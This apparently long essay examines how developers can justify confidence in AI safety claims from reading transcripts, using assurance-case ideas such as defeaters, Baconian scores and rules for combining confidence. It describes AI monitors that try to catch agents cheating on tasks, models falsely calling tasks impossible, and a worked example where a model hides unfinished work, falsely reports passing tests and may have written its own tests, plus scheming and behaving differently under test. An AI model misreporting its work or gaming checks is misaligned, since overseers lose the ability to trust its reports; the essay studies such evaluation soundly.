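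The sample was stratified to include every category of shortcut, and the two figures together imply that chance agreement was only about 50%. Shortcuts might be much rarer in ordinary use. If they occurred in 1% of runs, and the AI judge were wrong about 3% of runs both with and without shortcuts, agreement would still be 97%, but kappa would fall to about 0.38 and only a quarter of the judge's flags would be correct. The annotator also confirmed that all 30 sampled runs marked as clean by a simple rule were clean, but by the rule of three, up to about 10% of such runs could still contain a shortcut.

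Dubois and colleagues obtained an even better score with an AI reader that looked for refusals in cybersecurity tests. On 400 labelled samples, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.998. Refusals are easy to recognise, however, and the researcher who labelled the samples considered the labelling relatively objective. While reviewing the results, the team noticed that some models had abandoned the task and claimed it was impossible. The definition of refusal didn't cover this, so they had to extend it. The nearly perfect score showed that the AI reader applied the original definition as the researcher did, but not that the definition was adequate.

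At the other extreme, an AI judge of a commercial agent's conversations caught only a fifth of the problems. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has likewise found AI readers more promising for detecting explicit signs of cheating than subtle ones. Dubois and colleagues list some weaknesses that human readers don't usually have. An AI reader may start doing the task in the transcript instead of judging it, report content that isn't there, or favour outputs from models like itself. It can also lose track of details in the middle of a long text, as a tired person can.

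The AI reader's ability matters too. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested whether AI monitors can distinguish an agent that tries to cheat from one that fails honestly. The more capable monitor, a Gemini model, did this better than a smaller model given the same inputs. When the two models attempted the clean version of the task themselves, the Gemini model succeeded nine times out of ten and the smaller one two times out of ten. A monitor that can't do the task may have trouble recognizing an honest attempt. The study's standard allowed false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures, which would still produce many false accusations where cheating is rare.

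So when is an AI reader, checked by a person, better evidence than a person reading alone? Take a behaviour that occurs in about 10% of 10,000 transcripts, and a person with time to read 200 at random. From those 200 alone, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If an AI reads all 10,000, the developer can use the 200 to correct its verdicts:

estimated rate = AI's rate on all transcripts + (person's rate − AI's rate) on the 200

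If the person and the AI disagree on 3% of transcripts, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, the same as if the person had read about 570 transcripts without the AI. If they disagree on 10%, it rises to about 2.3 points, which is worse than using the person's 200 readings alone. The correction removes the AI's bias on average only because the 200 transcripts are a random sample. It can't remove the person's own errors, so the person should read blind.

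With a rare problem, the 200 will probably contain no examples, so the AI is more useful as a filter that picks out transcripts for the person to read. Even an AI that catches only 20% of the problems helps. If it flags 3% of all transcripts, a flagged transcript is nearly seven times (0.20 / 0.03) as likely to contain the problem as one chosen at random from the whole set. If a perfect reader finds nothing in 300 randomly chosen flagged transcripts, the upper bound on the problem's rate is about 0.15%, compared with 1% if the 300 had been chosen from the whole set. The lower figure holds only if the AI catches 20% of the cases of the problem in question.

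A person reading a few transcripts has the advantage when nobody yet knows what to look for. Dubois and colleagues put manual reading before the design of any AI reader. In their example, they discovered the refusals by reading transcripts to find out why a model had scored so badly. A keyword search then found some refusals but missed others that were worded differently. After that, they built the AI reader that could count them.

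## Which doubts can defeat an eyeballed example, and what answers them?

A set of examples may show less than it seems to if the selection was biased, the sample was small or the readers were inattentive. Assurance engineers call such problems defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The term comes from the philosopher John Pollock's work on defeasible reasoning, in which good reasons support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so new information can overturn the conclusion.

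### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, brought Pollock's ideas into assurance. They explain them with the argument "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen", and someone can object to it in three ways:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For example, Harry has renounced his citizenship.
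- An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, whether or not the claim is true. If Harry's parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, his birth there did not make him British, though he may have become British later.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to think that the evidence itself is wrong. Perhaps Harry was really born in London.

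Pollock described rebutting and undercutting defeaters, and Goodenough and colleagues took undermining from later work by Henry Prakken.

Staff conclude from the 50 clean transcripts that the model doesn't deceive users. A transcript in which the model deceives a user would rebut that conclusion. Proof that the readers miss most lies would undercut it, and proof that the transcripts came from a different model would undermine it. Rebutting defeaters therefore challenge the useful claim itself, undercutting defeaters challenge the step from the measured claim to the useful claim, and undermining defeaters challenge the measured claim.

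An undercutting defeater moves the likelihood ratio toward 1, so the assessor's confidence ends up near the prior. It gives no reason to think that the model deceives people. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, reflect this in their rules by marking a claim with an open doubt as "unsupported", not "false". The claims that depend on it, up to the top-level claim, are also marked unsupported until somebody resolves the doubt.

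Whether a doubt is undermining or undercutting can depend on how the developer words the measured claim. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, treats doubt about how engineers selected supposedly random tests as undermining, because the tests may not be random. If a developer says only "we read 50 transcripts", doubt about the selection is undercutting, because the statement is true however the developer picked them.

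### Confidence from removing doubts

Eliminative argumentation builds an assurance argument around its defeaters. It goes back to Francis Bacon, who held in 1620 that a general claim earns support by surviving attempts to refute it, not by collecting instances that agree with it. Goodenough and colleagues hold that a successful test adds no support until someone identifies the doubt it removes.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, work through an example that resembles transcript reading. The claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and the usage logs show no user errors. Each piece of evidence raises its own doubts. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, the trials may have been too few, and the users or the conditions may have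 been atypical. In the example, the engineers remove all of these doubts except the two about atypical users and conditions.

If investigation shows that a doubt is justified, the developer has to change something. Goodenough and colleagues describe a system that sometimes fails in the cold. The engineers can fix it, or tell people not to use it below freezing and limit the claim to warmer conditions. Bloomfield and colleagues also let developers accept a doubt as a "residual doubt" if they can show that the risk is small enough, given its likelihood and consequences. Hawkins adds that the developer should monitor the system in use to answer doubts about what will happen after release.

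### Counting doubts

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as a Baconian probability, written i|n and read "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts people have listed and i is the number they have removed. The keypad claim, with four of its six doubts removed, scores 4|6. The score can't be reduced like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts open and 1|2 leaves only one.

The Baconian score also differs from the probability that the claim is true. In one example, a program has four blocks of code, each with a one in a thousand chance of containing a gross error. Before any test, the probability that the program has no such error is 0.999⁴, or 0.996. A test that runs three of the blocks successfully raises that probability only to 0.999, but it moves the Baconian score from 0|4 to 3|4. The score shows how much the test contributed, which a reader couldn't tell from the 0.999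 alone.

But the score doesn't reflect how serious each doubt is. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, traces the score to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used i|n as a rank. Cohen's example was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. After bees returned to sugar on blue cardboard, von Frisch varied the food source's shape, smell and other features to see whether one of these explained their return. Cohen ordered such tests by importance and made each include the ones before it, so a higher rank always meant stronger support, and repeating the same test could never raise the rank.

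Goodenough and colleagues drop this ordering and count only how many doubts have been removed. If one doubt is grave and another is minor, removing either gives 1|2. They reply that developers shouldn't list low-impact doubts, just as they wouldn't list negligible hazards in a safety case. This keeps trivial doubts off the list, but the remaining ones can still differ greatly in importance. Graydon recommends giving the count a different name from Cohen's rank and studying whether it is valid.

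The score also depends on how people divide the doubts and which ones they think of. If the engineers in the programming example list the paths through the program instead of the blocks, the same test scores 1|2 instead of 3|4, though one doubt remains either way. A developer who lists two easy doubts and removes both scores 2|2. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that no list is complete, and advise readers to look at the remaining doubts rather than the ratio.

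Engineers also disagree about whether removing a doubt adds confidence or only restores the confidence people had before anyone raised it (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*). The answer depends on what the assessor already believed. An assessor who had allowed for careless readers should become more confident on learning that the readers caught nearly every planted problem, while one who had never considered carelessness should end up about as confident as before.

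### The main doubts about inspection

| Doubt | Type | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody picked the examples by an undisclosed rule | Undercutting, or undermining if the developer called the sample random | A rule fixed in advance, and the number of examples examined |
| The conditions differ from real use | Undercutting | A random sample from real use |
| The reader misses many problems | Undercutting | Planted problems that are rare and look natural |
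| The reader had no null comparison | Undercutting | The same reader's verdicts on material known to lack the effect |
| The record is incomplete or false | Undermining | A comparison with logs that the model can't alter |
| The model's stated reasoning is not the real cause of its behaviour | Undercutting | An experiment that removes the supposed cause and checks whether the behaviour changes |
| The model behaves differently under test | Undercutting | Transcripts from real use, or tests that the model can't tell from it |
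| The examples come from an earlier version | Undermining | Version numbers in the records, and new runs if they don't match |
| The measured claim falls short of the useful one | Undercutting | A theory that connects the two, with evidence for its side-claims |
| Somebody has found a genuine counterexample | Rebutting | A change to the model or to the claim |

Most of these doubts are undercutting. Reading more transcripts of the same kind would not remove any doubt in the table, just as von Frisch could not have ruled out smell by offering the same blue card again. Developers can also answer many of the doubts by narrowing the claim.

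### A worked fragment: reporting unfinished work

Suppose a developer claims that its model reports its unfinished work truthfully. As evidence, the developer offers 200 transcripts of coding tasks in which staff found no false reports.

The developer drew the 200 transcripts at random, using a seed from an outsider, from all the coding tasks its staff gave the model in the past month. The version number in each record matches the model it is about to release. Logs from the computers on which the model worked agree with the transcripts. These three facts remove the doubts about selection, version and records. The lack of a null comparison doesn't matter here, because that comparison measures false alarms and the readers raised no alarms. It would matter if the staff also claimed that this model seemed more candid than its predecessor.

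In 40 of the runs, the model said that it had left something unfinished. These transcripts could hardly have counted against the claim, even though they look like the best evidence for it. If the model concealed unfinished work, it did so in the other 160 runs, where it reported success. A false report of success reads much like a true one, and when the developer plants 20 false reports among the readers' ordinary transcripts, the readers catch only eight.

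The staff therefore stop relying on reading and instead rerun the tests and check the files for all 160 runs. This removes the doubt about the readers, but it also produces two counterexamples, runs in which the model left work unfinished and didn't disclose it. In total, the model left work unfinished in 42 runs and disclosed it in 40.

The developer can't tell whether the two false reports were lies or mistakes. In its written reasoning, the model stated that the tests had passed, but that reasoning may not be what led to the report, and the developer has done no experiment to find out. It can say only how often the reports were accurate. That rate is weak evidence of how accurate reports to customers would be, because customers set different tasks. The model may also take more care when it recognises that it is working for its developer.

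Leaving out the null comparison, nine doubts apply, and the developer has removed four of them (selection, version, records and the readers), for a score of 4|9. The evidence does support a narrower claim: "On coding tasks from our own staff, this version discloses unfinished work in at least 86% of the runs where it leaves any." (The 86% is the 95% lower bound for 40 out of 42, if the runs are independent.) The new claim doesn't mention customers, motives or a perfect record, so the other five doubts no longer apply and the score rises to 9|9 without any new evidence.

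The decision to release the model, however, depends on a claim about customers. If the developer uses the narrow claim to support that one, the doubts about conditions and about behaviour under test apply again. To remove them, the developer needs a sample from customers' use, perhaps from a limited release.

Even a score of 9|9 covers only the doubts on the list. Suppose a critic then finds that the model wrote many of the tests that the staff reran. Incomplete work may be able to pass those tests, so there could be many more than two false reports. The score drops only to 9|10, although this one doubt could invalidate the 86%.

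### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

The people who list the doubts often want the claim to be true. The standard cautionary example is the safety case for the British Nimrod aircraft. In 2006, a mid-air fire on a Nimrod killed all 14 people on board (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers", according to passages from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

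Thirty years of flying is evidence of an aircraft's safety, but an aircraft changes as it ages, so its early record may be a poor guide to its present condition. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, lists neglect of ageing and "prior assumptions of safety" among the things that had gone wrong with military safety cases. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating months of uneventful use by its staff as a reason not to look hard for problems.

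The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases more generally, arguing, in Hawkins's summary, that engineers who presume a system is safe look for evidence that agrees and tend to ignore the rest. The problem gets worse if they write the case after the design is complete, when they are under pressure to show that the system is safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, reject the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but find the worry about confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that avoiding the bias altogether is extremely difficult or even impossible.

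Defenders of safety cases reply that a documented search for defeaters counters the bias. Hawkins wants developers to write down what could be wrong with each level of the argument before they continue to the next. In the insulin pump example, this reveals that an allergic reaction to the pump's materials is missing from the hazard log. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to raise doubts deliberately, and their software can keep the refuted doubts on record for later reviewers. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company asks its engineers to argue that the system is unsafe, so that any bias helps them find faults.

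The reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The insulin pump is an illustration, and BlackBerry QNX was describing its own practice. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners and found that defeaters were among the three most common ways of assessing confidence, along with peer review and checklists. But the researchers recruited them through their own professional networks, and popularity doesn't show that a method works. Habli and colleagues found little serious research on whether safety cases are worth the effort.

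A biased team can still write down only the doubts it knows it can answer. For transcripts, a better safeguard would be to ask someone with no stake in the release to list the doubts before the reading starts. The developer could then still address them by changing the sample, planting problems or keeping extra logs.

### Defeater Cards

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording doubts. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for good documentation, such as stating how somebody found the doubt, which version of the system it concerns and what risk remains. The card turns these into six questions:

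- What part of the argument does the doubt concern?
- Why does it matter?
- Who raised or reviewed it, and with what expertise?
- When does the problem arise?
- Where in the system, and under what conditions?
- How has the developer answered it, and what are the limits of that answer?

A status field records whether the doubt is open, mitigated or residual. The questions are meant to prevent vague entries. Gohar and colleagues complain that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work." A note that "the transcripts may be unrepresentative" is almost as vague. A card for the doubt about tests in the coding example would have to identify the runs in which the model wrote its own tests and explain how the staff checked them.

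Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two cases, a drone and a circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more cards covering seven systems. The drone's safety case assumed that combining several sensors makes detection of other aircraft more reliable. The card describes how disagreement between the sensors can instead make the drone switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". The card also shows that a completed form can contain an incomplete answer. Its remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which helps with glare but not with radar clutter, another cause the card lists. A reviewer can at least see the mismatch, because the cause and the remedy are side by side.

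These cases show that the researchers can use their own form, but not that it helps other people find more doubts or helps reviewers make better decisions. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer lists minor doubts and omits serious ones to make an assurance case look robust. To prevent it, they suggest formal criteria for completeness, automatic searches of logs and past failures for missing doubts, and third-party assessment.

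## How far can inspection raise confidence in the top-level claim?

A developer that has answered the doubts about its transcripts can justify some confidence in a low-level claim, such as "the model does not often deceive users". The decision to release the model depends on a claim several steps higher in the argument, which also needs support from tests, monitoring and assumptions about customers. How much the low-level claim raises confidence in the higher one depends on the rule for combining claims. Engineers disagree about which rule to use, and many would rather not use one.

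### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby offered two rules when they introduced Assurance 2.0 in 2020. If the subclaims are independent, the assessor multiplies the confidence in each:

conf(parent) ≥ c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The result is a minimum because the parent claim may still be true when one of the reasons for it is false. If the subclaims may be related, the assessor adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence:

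doubt(parent) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

If confidence is 0.95 in one subclaim and 0.90 in another, the product rule gives 0.855 confidence that both hold, and the sum of doubts gives 0.85. The lower figure is the worst case, where the two subclaims never fail together, so doubts of 5% and 10% add to 15%. This figure is the Fréchet lower bound, which holds however the subclaims are related.

Under either rule, inspection can raise confidence in the top-level claim only slightly. Suppose the claim depends on four subclaims, each held with confidence 0.90, and transcripts support only one of them. The product is 0.66, and it would rise only to 0.73 even if the transcripts made that subclaim certain. If the assessor whose confidence rose from 0.70 to 0.735 after fifty clean transcripts held the other three subclaims at 0.90, their confidence in the top-level claim would rise from 0.510 to 0.536.

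Barrett and colleagues ran into the same problem with their cyberattack argument. One small part of it is the claim that the developer would take its AI system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. That claim depends on three subclaims (the developer detects the attack within a day, revises its safety case within five more days, and shuts the system down within one more day) and four side-claims. With made-up confidence figures between 0.6 and 0.9, the product rule gave 17% confidence in the claim and the sum of doubts gave zero. To reach 95% by either rule, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, and the full safety case has many more parts.

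In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending both rules for general use. The calculated confidence falls with every level of the argument, so the top-level claim always gets a very low figure, and the shape of the argument hardly affects it. A developer that splits a vague claim into several careful ones, each with a little doubt, gets a lower figure than one that leaves it vague. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the problem to a confusion between logic and probability. In logic, every subclaim must be true, whatever its purpose. But subclaims may cover different circumstances, or they may be different ways of checking the same thing, and in the second case each new subclaim ought to increase confidence.

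### Four ways to combine subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby's new method starts from all the ways the parent claim could be false. Each subclaim rules out some of these possibilities, and confidence in the parent claim depends on how much the subclaims together rule out. They distinguish four cases.

In the diversity case, the subclaims support the parent claim by different methods that are unlikely to fail together. In one example, engineers look for unreachable code both by testing a program and by analysing its text. They overlook unreachable code only if both methods miss it, so the assessor multiplies the doubts. If testing leaves a doubt of 5% and analysis leaves 10%, the combined doubt is 0.5%.

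In the partitioned case, each subclaim covers a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard or one kind of use. The assessor averages the confidence in the subclaims, weighting each by how much of the concern lies in its part. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else. If confidence in the respective subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%.

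In the containment case, one subclaim rules out nothing that another hasn't already ruled out, so confidence in the parent claim equals confidence in the stronger subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments in themselves, but the rule gives a safe minimum when nobody can show that two methods are independent.

In the cumulative case, each subclaim depends on the ones before it. The shutdown argument has this form, because a developer can't respond to an attack it hasn't detected. The assessor multiplies together the confidence in each step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The old product rule is exactly right here, and with confidence of 48% in detection, 81% in revision and 56% in shutdown, it gives 21.8%.

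Bloomfield and Rushby apply all the rules to the same three subclaims, with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| Rule | Formula | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | max(0, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 2) | 0.55 |
| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | c₁ × P(c₂ given c₁) × P(c₃ given both) | 0.761 |
| Partitioned | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | 0.865 |
| Containment | max(c₁, c₂, c₃) | 0.90 |
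| Diversity | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 0.997 |

The partitioned row uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the cumulative row uses conditional probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95. The same three figures can leave a doubt of 45% or 0.3%, depending on how the assessor thinks the subclaims are related. A developer who wants a high confidence figure therefore has a reason to describe its evidence as diverse.

The partitioned rule's weighted average gives the right confidence that the system is safe in whichever situation arises. It is too high for the claim that the system is safe in every situation. That claim can't be more probable than its weakest part, which is 80% in the example with two hazards. The weights also limit how much inspection can raise the average. If the transcripts cover only the part with 10% of the risk, perfect evidence there would raise the average by two points, from 90.5% to 92.5%.

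### Inspection beside a benchmark

Suppose a developer supports "the model does not often deceive users" in two ways. A benchmark with automatic scoring would leave a doubt of 10% on its own, and staff who read transcripts would leave a doubt of 20% on their own. If the benchmark and the readers are independent, the product of doubts is

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

Confidence in the claim is 98%, and reading has added eight points to the benchmark's 90%.

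Now suppose the staff read the same transcripts that the benchmark scored. If the model deceives users only in situations that those transcripts leave out, both methods will miss it. Say that this possibility accounts for six points of the benchmark's doubt and six points of the readers' doubt. The benchmark has four other points of doubt, because its scoring may be wrong, and the readers have 14, because they may overlook a lie. If these remaining errors are independent, the combined doubt is

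0.06 + (0.04 × 0.14) / 0.94 ≈ 0.066

Confidence is now about 93.4%, so reading has added 3.4 points instead of eight. Better readers can't raise confidence above 94%, because the last six points depend on what is in the transcripts. If the readers also overlook everything the scoring gets wrong, the containment rule applies and reading adds nothing to the 90%.

Bloomfield and Rushby make independence a side-claim and multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in that side-claim, which again gives a very cautious figure. In their example with testing and analysis, 90% confidence in the side-claim reduces the combined figure from 99.5% to about 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. An assessor can instead apply the containment rule where the side-claim fails, which gives 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 99%.

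The independence assumption matters most when confidence is low. With 49% confidence in each of two subclaims, multiplying the doubts gives a combined confidence of 74%, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. The assumption still matters when confidence is high, though the difference looks smaller. With subclaims at 95% and 90%, the combined confidence is 99.5% if they are independent and 95% if one contains the other, so the doubt is ten times as large in the second case, 5% rather than 0.5%.

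Anthropic let other subclaims compensate for the weaker evidence from its alignment assessment, relying on a kind of diversity among the subclaims. This is reasonable only to the extent that those subclaims would still hold if the people and programs reading the transcripts had missed something.

### What a second item of evidence adds

Barrett and colleagues take from Bloomfield and Rushby a formula for the value of a second item of evidence, E₂, when the assessor already has E₁:

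P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which E₂ raises confidence in the claim. The right side is large when E₂ would be unlikely given E₁ alone, but likely if the claim is also true. In the cyberattack argument, for example, a developer might look for new attacks in criminals' chat groups and in reports shared by companies' security teams. The reports are more useful if they tend to reveal attacks that don't appear in the chat groups.

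The assessor who read fifty clean transcripts and reached a confidence of 0.735 can use this formula to decide what to do next. On the figures used earlier, a deceptive model that has produced fifty clean transcripts probably lies rarely, so it has about a 92% chance of producing another fifty, compared with 95% for an honest model. The assessor therefore has about a 94% chance of seeing a clean second batch, which would raise confidence only from 0.735 to 0.741.

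Suppose the developer instead puts the model in situations where lying would benefit it. An honest model again has a 95% chance of a clean result, but a model that lies rarely has a 40% chance, and one that lies often has a 10% chance. The assessor now gives a clean result only about an 80% chance. If the result is clean, confidence rises from 0.735 to 0.875. Reading the second batch might take as long as running this test, but a clean result on the test adds over 20 times as many percentage points of confidence.

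The product of doubts can overstate confidence, as the same example shows. If the assessor treated the two batches of fifty as diverse subclaims, each with a confidence of 0.735, the rule would give 0.93 instead of 0.741. This is too high because both batches miss the same rare lies, and because each 0.735 already includes the assessor's confidence of 0.70 before reading anything, which the rule counts twice. With this double counting, even two pieces of irrelevant evidence would appear to raise confidence from 0.70 to 0.91.

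Bloomfield and Rushby start from complete doubt, which evidence then removes. Yet they take the confidence in each evidence-based claim from its posterior probability, which includes the prior. This does little harm if the evidence is strong and the assessor started out neutral. For subclaims at 0.95 and 0.90 and a prior of 0.50, Bayes' rule gives 99.4% and the product of doubts gives 99.5%. But eyeballed examples are often weak evidence about a model that the developer already trusts, and then the product of doubts can be badly wrong.

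For more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which facts influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each. Their example models software tests with an unreliable oracle. On their figures, which they say they "plucked from the air", correct software passes 98.5% of the time and incorrect software passes 33% of the time. If the engineers first confirm that the specification is easy to test against, which makes a good oracle more likely, incorrect software passes only 13% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass then rises from about 3 to 7.5 with no extra tests. A developer could similarly strengthen the evidence from transcript reading by checking its readers before giving them more to read.

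### The case against calculated confidence

These rules all turn judgements into numbers, and some engineers doubt the numbers mean much. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian belief networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which separate belief that a claim is true from belief that it is false and leave the rest as uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed it slightly to see whether the result still made sense. They found implausible results for nine techniques and had no suitable example for the other three.

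In six of the techniques, good evidence could hide missing or contrary evidence. In one example, a system had 21 hazards. When the evidence about one hazard changed from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable, the calculated support for "all hazards are dealt with" fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the argument still counted as acceptable under that technique. Similarly, a confirmed case of sabotage in a set of transcripts could barely change the average if the model behaved well in 20 other areas.

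Three techniques gave different results depending on how the analyst divided up the hazards. Graydon and Holloway described 19 of a system's hazards as a single hazard, and the calculated support fell from 0.77 to 0.08, even though the system and the bad evidence were the same. In another technique, confidence that a system was safe fell only from 90% to 86% when confidence that its hazard list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%.

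Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that any of the techniques worked. Most proposals offered only an example with a plausible answer. One included an experiment with 31 master's students, which used the same data to set up and test the technique. Another included a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about the technique. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. They suggested testing whether different analysts get similar results from the same argument, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

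Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these counterexamples because assessors calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound and dealing with its defeaters. Assessors would not accept a subclaim with strong evidence against it, so they would stop before averaging. They also multiply the average by their confidence in completeness, so a drop in that confidence from 99.9% to 85% would lower the final figure from 89.9% to 76.5%.

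Bloomfield and Rushby discuss how the division of hazards affects average confidence across subclaims. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If someone splits the stronger subclaim into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole. That is true of tests, but a developer can easily divide "the model behaves well in coding tasks" into ten subclaims, one for each programming language, and feel just as sure about each.

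Bloomfield and Rushby's reply works for glaring problems but is less convincing for a subclaim that an assessor only just accepts. If 19 subclaims are at 95% and one is at 60%, the average is still 93%, and the only protection is the assessor's judgement about the weak one. The reply also doesn't meet the demand for validation, because they support the new method with derivations and worked examples, not with tests of whether assessors using it make better decisions. They do claim less for their method than some earlier authors did for theirs. In a March 2026 revision, they recommend it as an additional tool and keep logic and the search for defeaters as the main criteria.

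Other researchers still prefer to separate disbelief from uncertainty. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives each claim three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and propagates all three up through the argument. This would distinguish a team that has read no transcripts from one that has read hundreds and found mixed results, although both might say "50%". Bloomfield and Rushby consider such methods a poor fit for their framework because the methods combine assessment of the argument's soundness and its strength in one calculation.

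### What practitioners do

Practitioners who write assurance cases mostly avoid calculating confidence. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 of them. All used review, 12 used defeaters and 9 used checklists, but only 2 had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

Several of their objections concern the inputs. One method needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each higher claim, and an industrial safety case can have about 500 nodes. Two experts may well choose different numbers, and nobody can say which expert to trust. Others questioned the output, asking whether a result of 0.82 would be enough to deploy the system, and whether 0.87 would be. Some thought that a number with no basis in reality was worse than none, because managers who would question a verbal judgement might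 accept a figure.

The practitioners' own methods have weaknesses too. One participant thought engineers trust peer review too much, and others said nobody knows when to stop looking for defeaters. Still, one participant's company found about 25 new problems the first time it searched for doubts in a product it had already written several safety cases for. Diemert and colleagues found that only six of the 19 participants had used a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy, while 14 had used one to communicate with managers and others involved. Most of these engineers, then, assess confidence to find and explain weaknesses, and a precise figure would add little to that.

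### Two attempts with frontier AI

Researchers have tried both approaches on AI safety cases. Barrett and colleagues wanted numbers that other people could reproduce, so they replaced the human experts in the Delphi method with language models. In this method, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The team used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, spread across 40 assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. They averaged the final estimates, giving more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

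Barrett and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were less extreme than those of the site's human forecasters and better calibrated, meaning that they more closely matched how often the events happened. They then used it to estimate how likely eight doubts about the cyberattack argument were to prove justified. Seven came out between 62% and 73%, including the concern that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. The eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, came out at 19%. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, the results typically varied by four to seven points.

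This shows that the procedure gives similar answers each time, as Barrett and colleagues wanted, but a biased expert can also be consistent. Copies of one model share the same training, whatever roles they play, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts. The Metaculus check also used questions about public events with known answers. Whether a developer's staff would ignore their own emergency protocol is a different kind of question, and Barrett and colleagues had no known answers to check those estimates against.

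*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the opposite choice. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Using the comparison behind the confirmation measures, they gave the evidence for each claim one of five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, or disconfirmation.

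The reviewers based each grade on whether the tests represented the ability in question, whether the results clearly showed poor performance, and whether those results would carry over to real use. They found that the evidence moderately confirmed the narrow claims that the model did not reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weakly confirmed the claims that mattered to the safety case, which were that the model lacked the abilities in deployment.

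The main findings include no numbers, and subjectivity was only one of the reasons. The items of evidence overlapped, so combining their likelihood ratios would have counted some evidence more than once. The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and applied to deployment, and more exact arithmetic would not have settled them. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the exercise because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the resulting grades directly useful. The team did not assess confidence in the top-level claim because too many defeaters were still open.

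Made-up numbers can illustrate what the gap between "moderate" and "weak" means for inspection. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model lacks an ability in tests and 60% confident that, if so, it also lacks the ability in deployment. The cumulative argument then supports the deployment claim with 0.90 × 0.60, or 54%, confidence. If staff read many more transcripts from the same tests and raise the 90% to 99%, confidence in the deployment claim rises to 59%. If they instead read transcripts from a limited release and raise the 60% to 80%, it rises to 72%.

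## What has looking at model internals established, and where has it misled?

A developer can look inside the model instead of reading more transcripts. A display of the model's internals might reveal something missing from the transcripts, such as a plan to deceive the user, but somebody has to interpret it. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly found that displays whose meaning seemed obvious revealed little about the model, and they have developed ways to check such interpretations.

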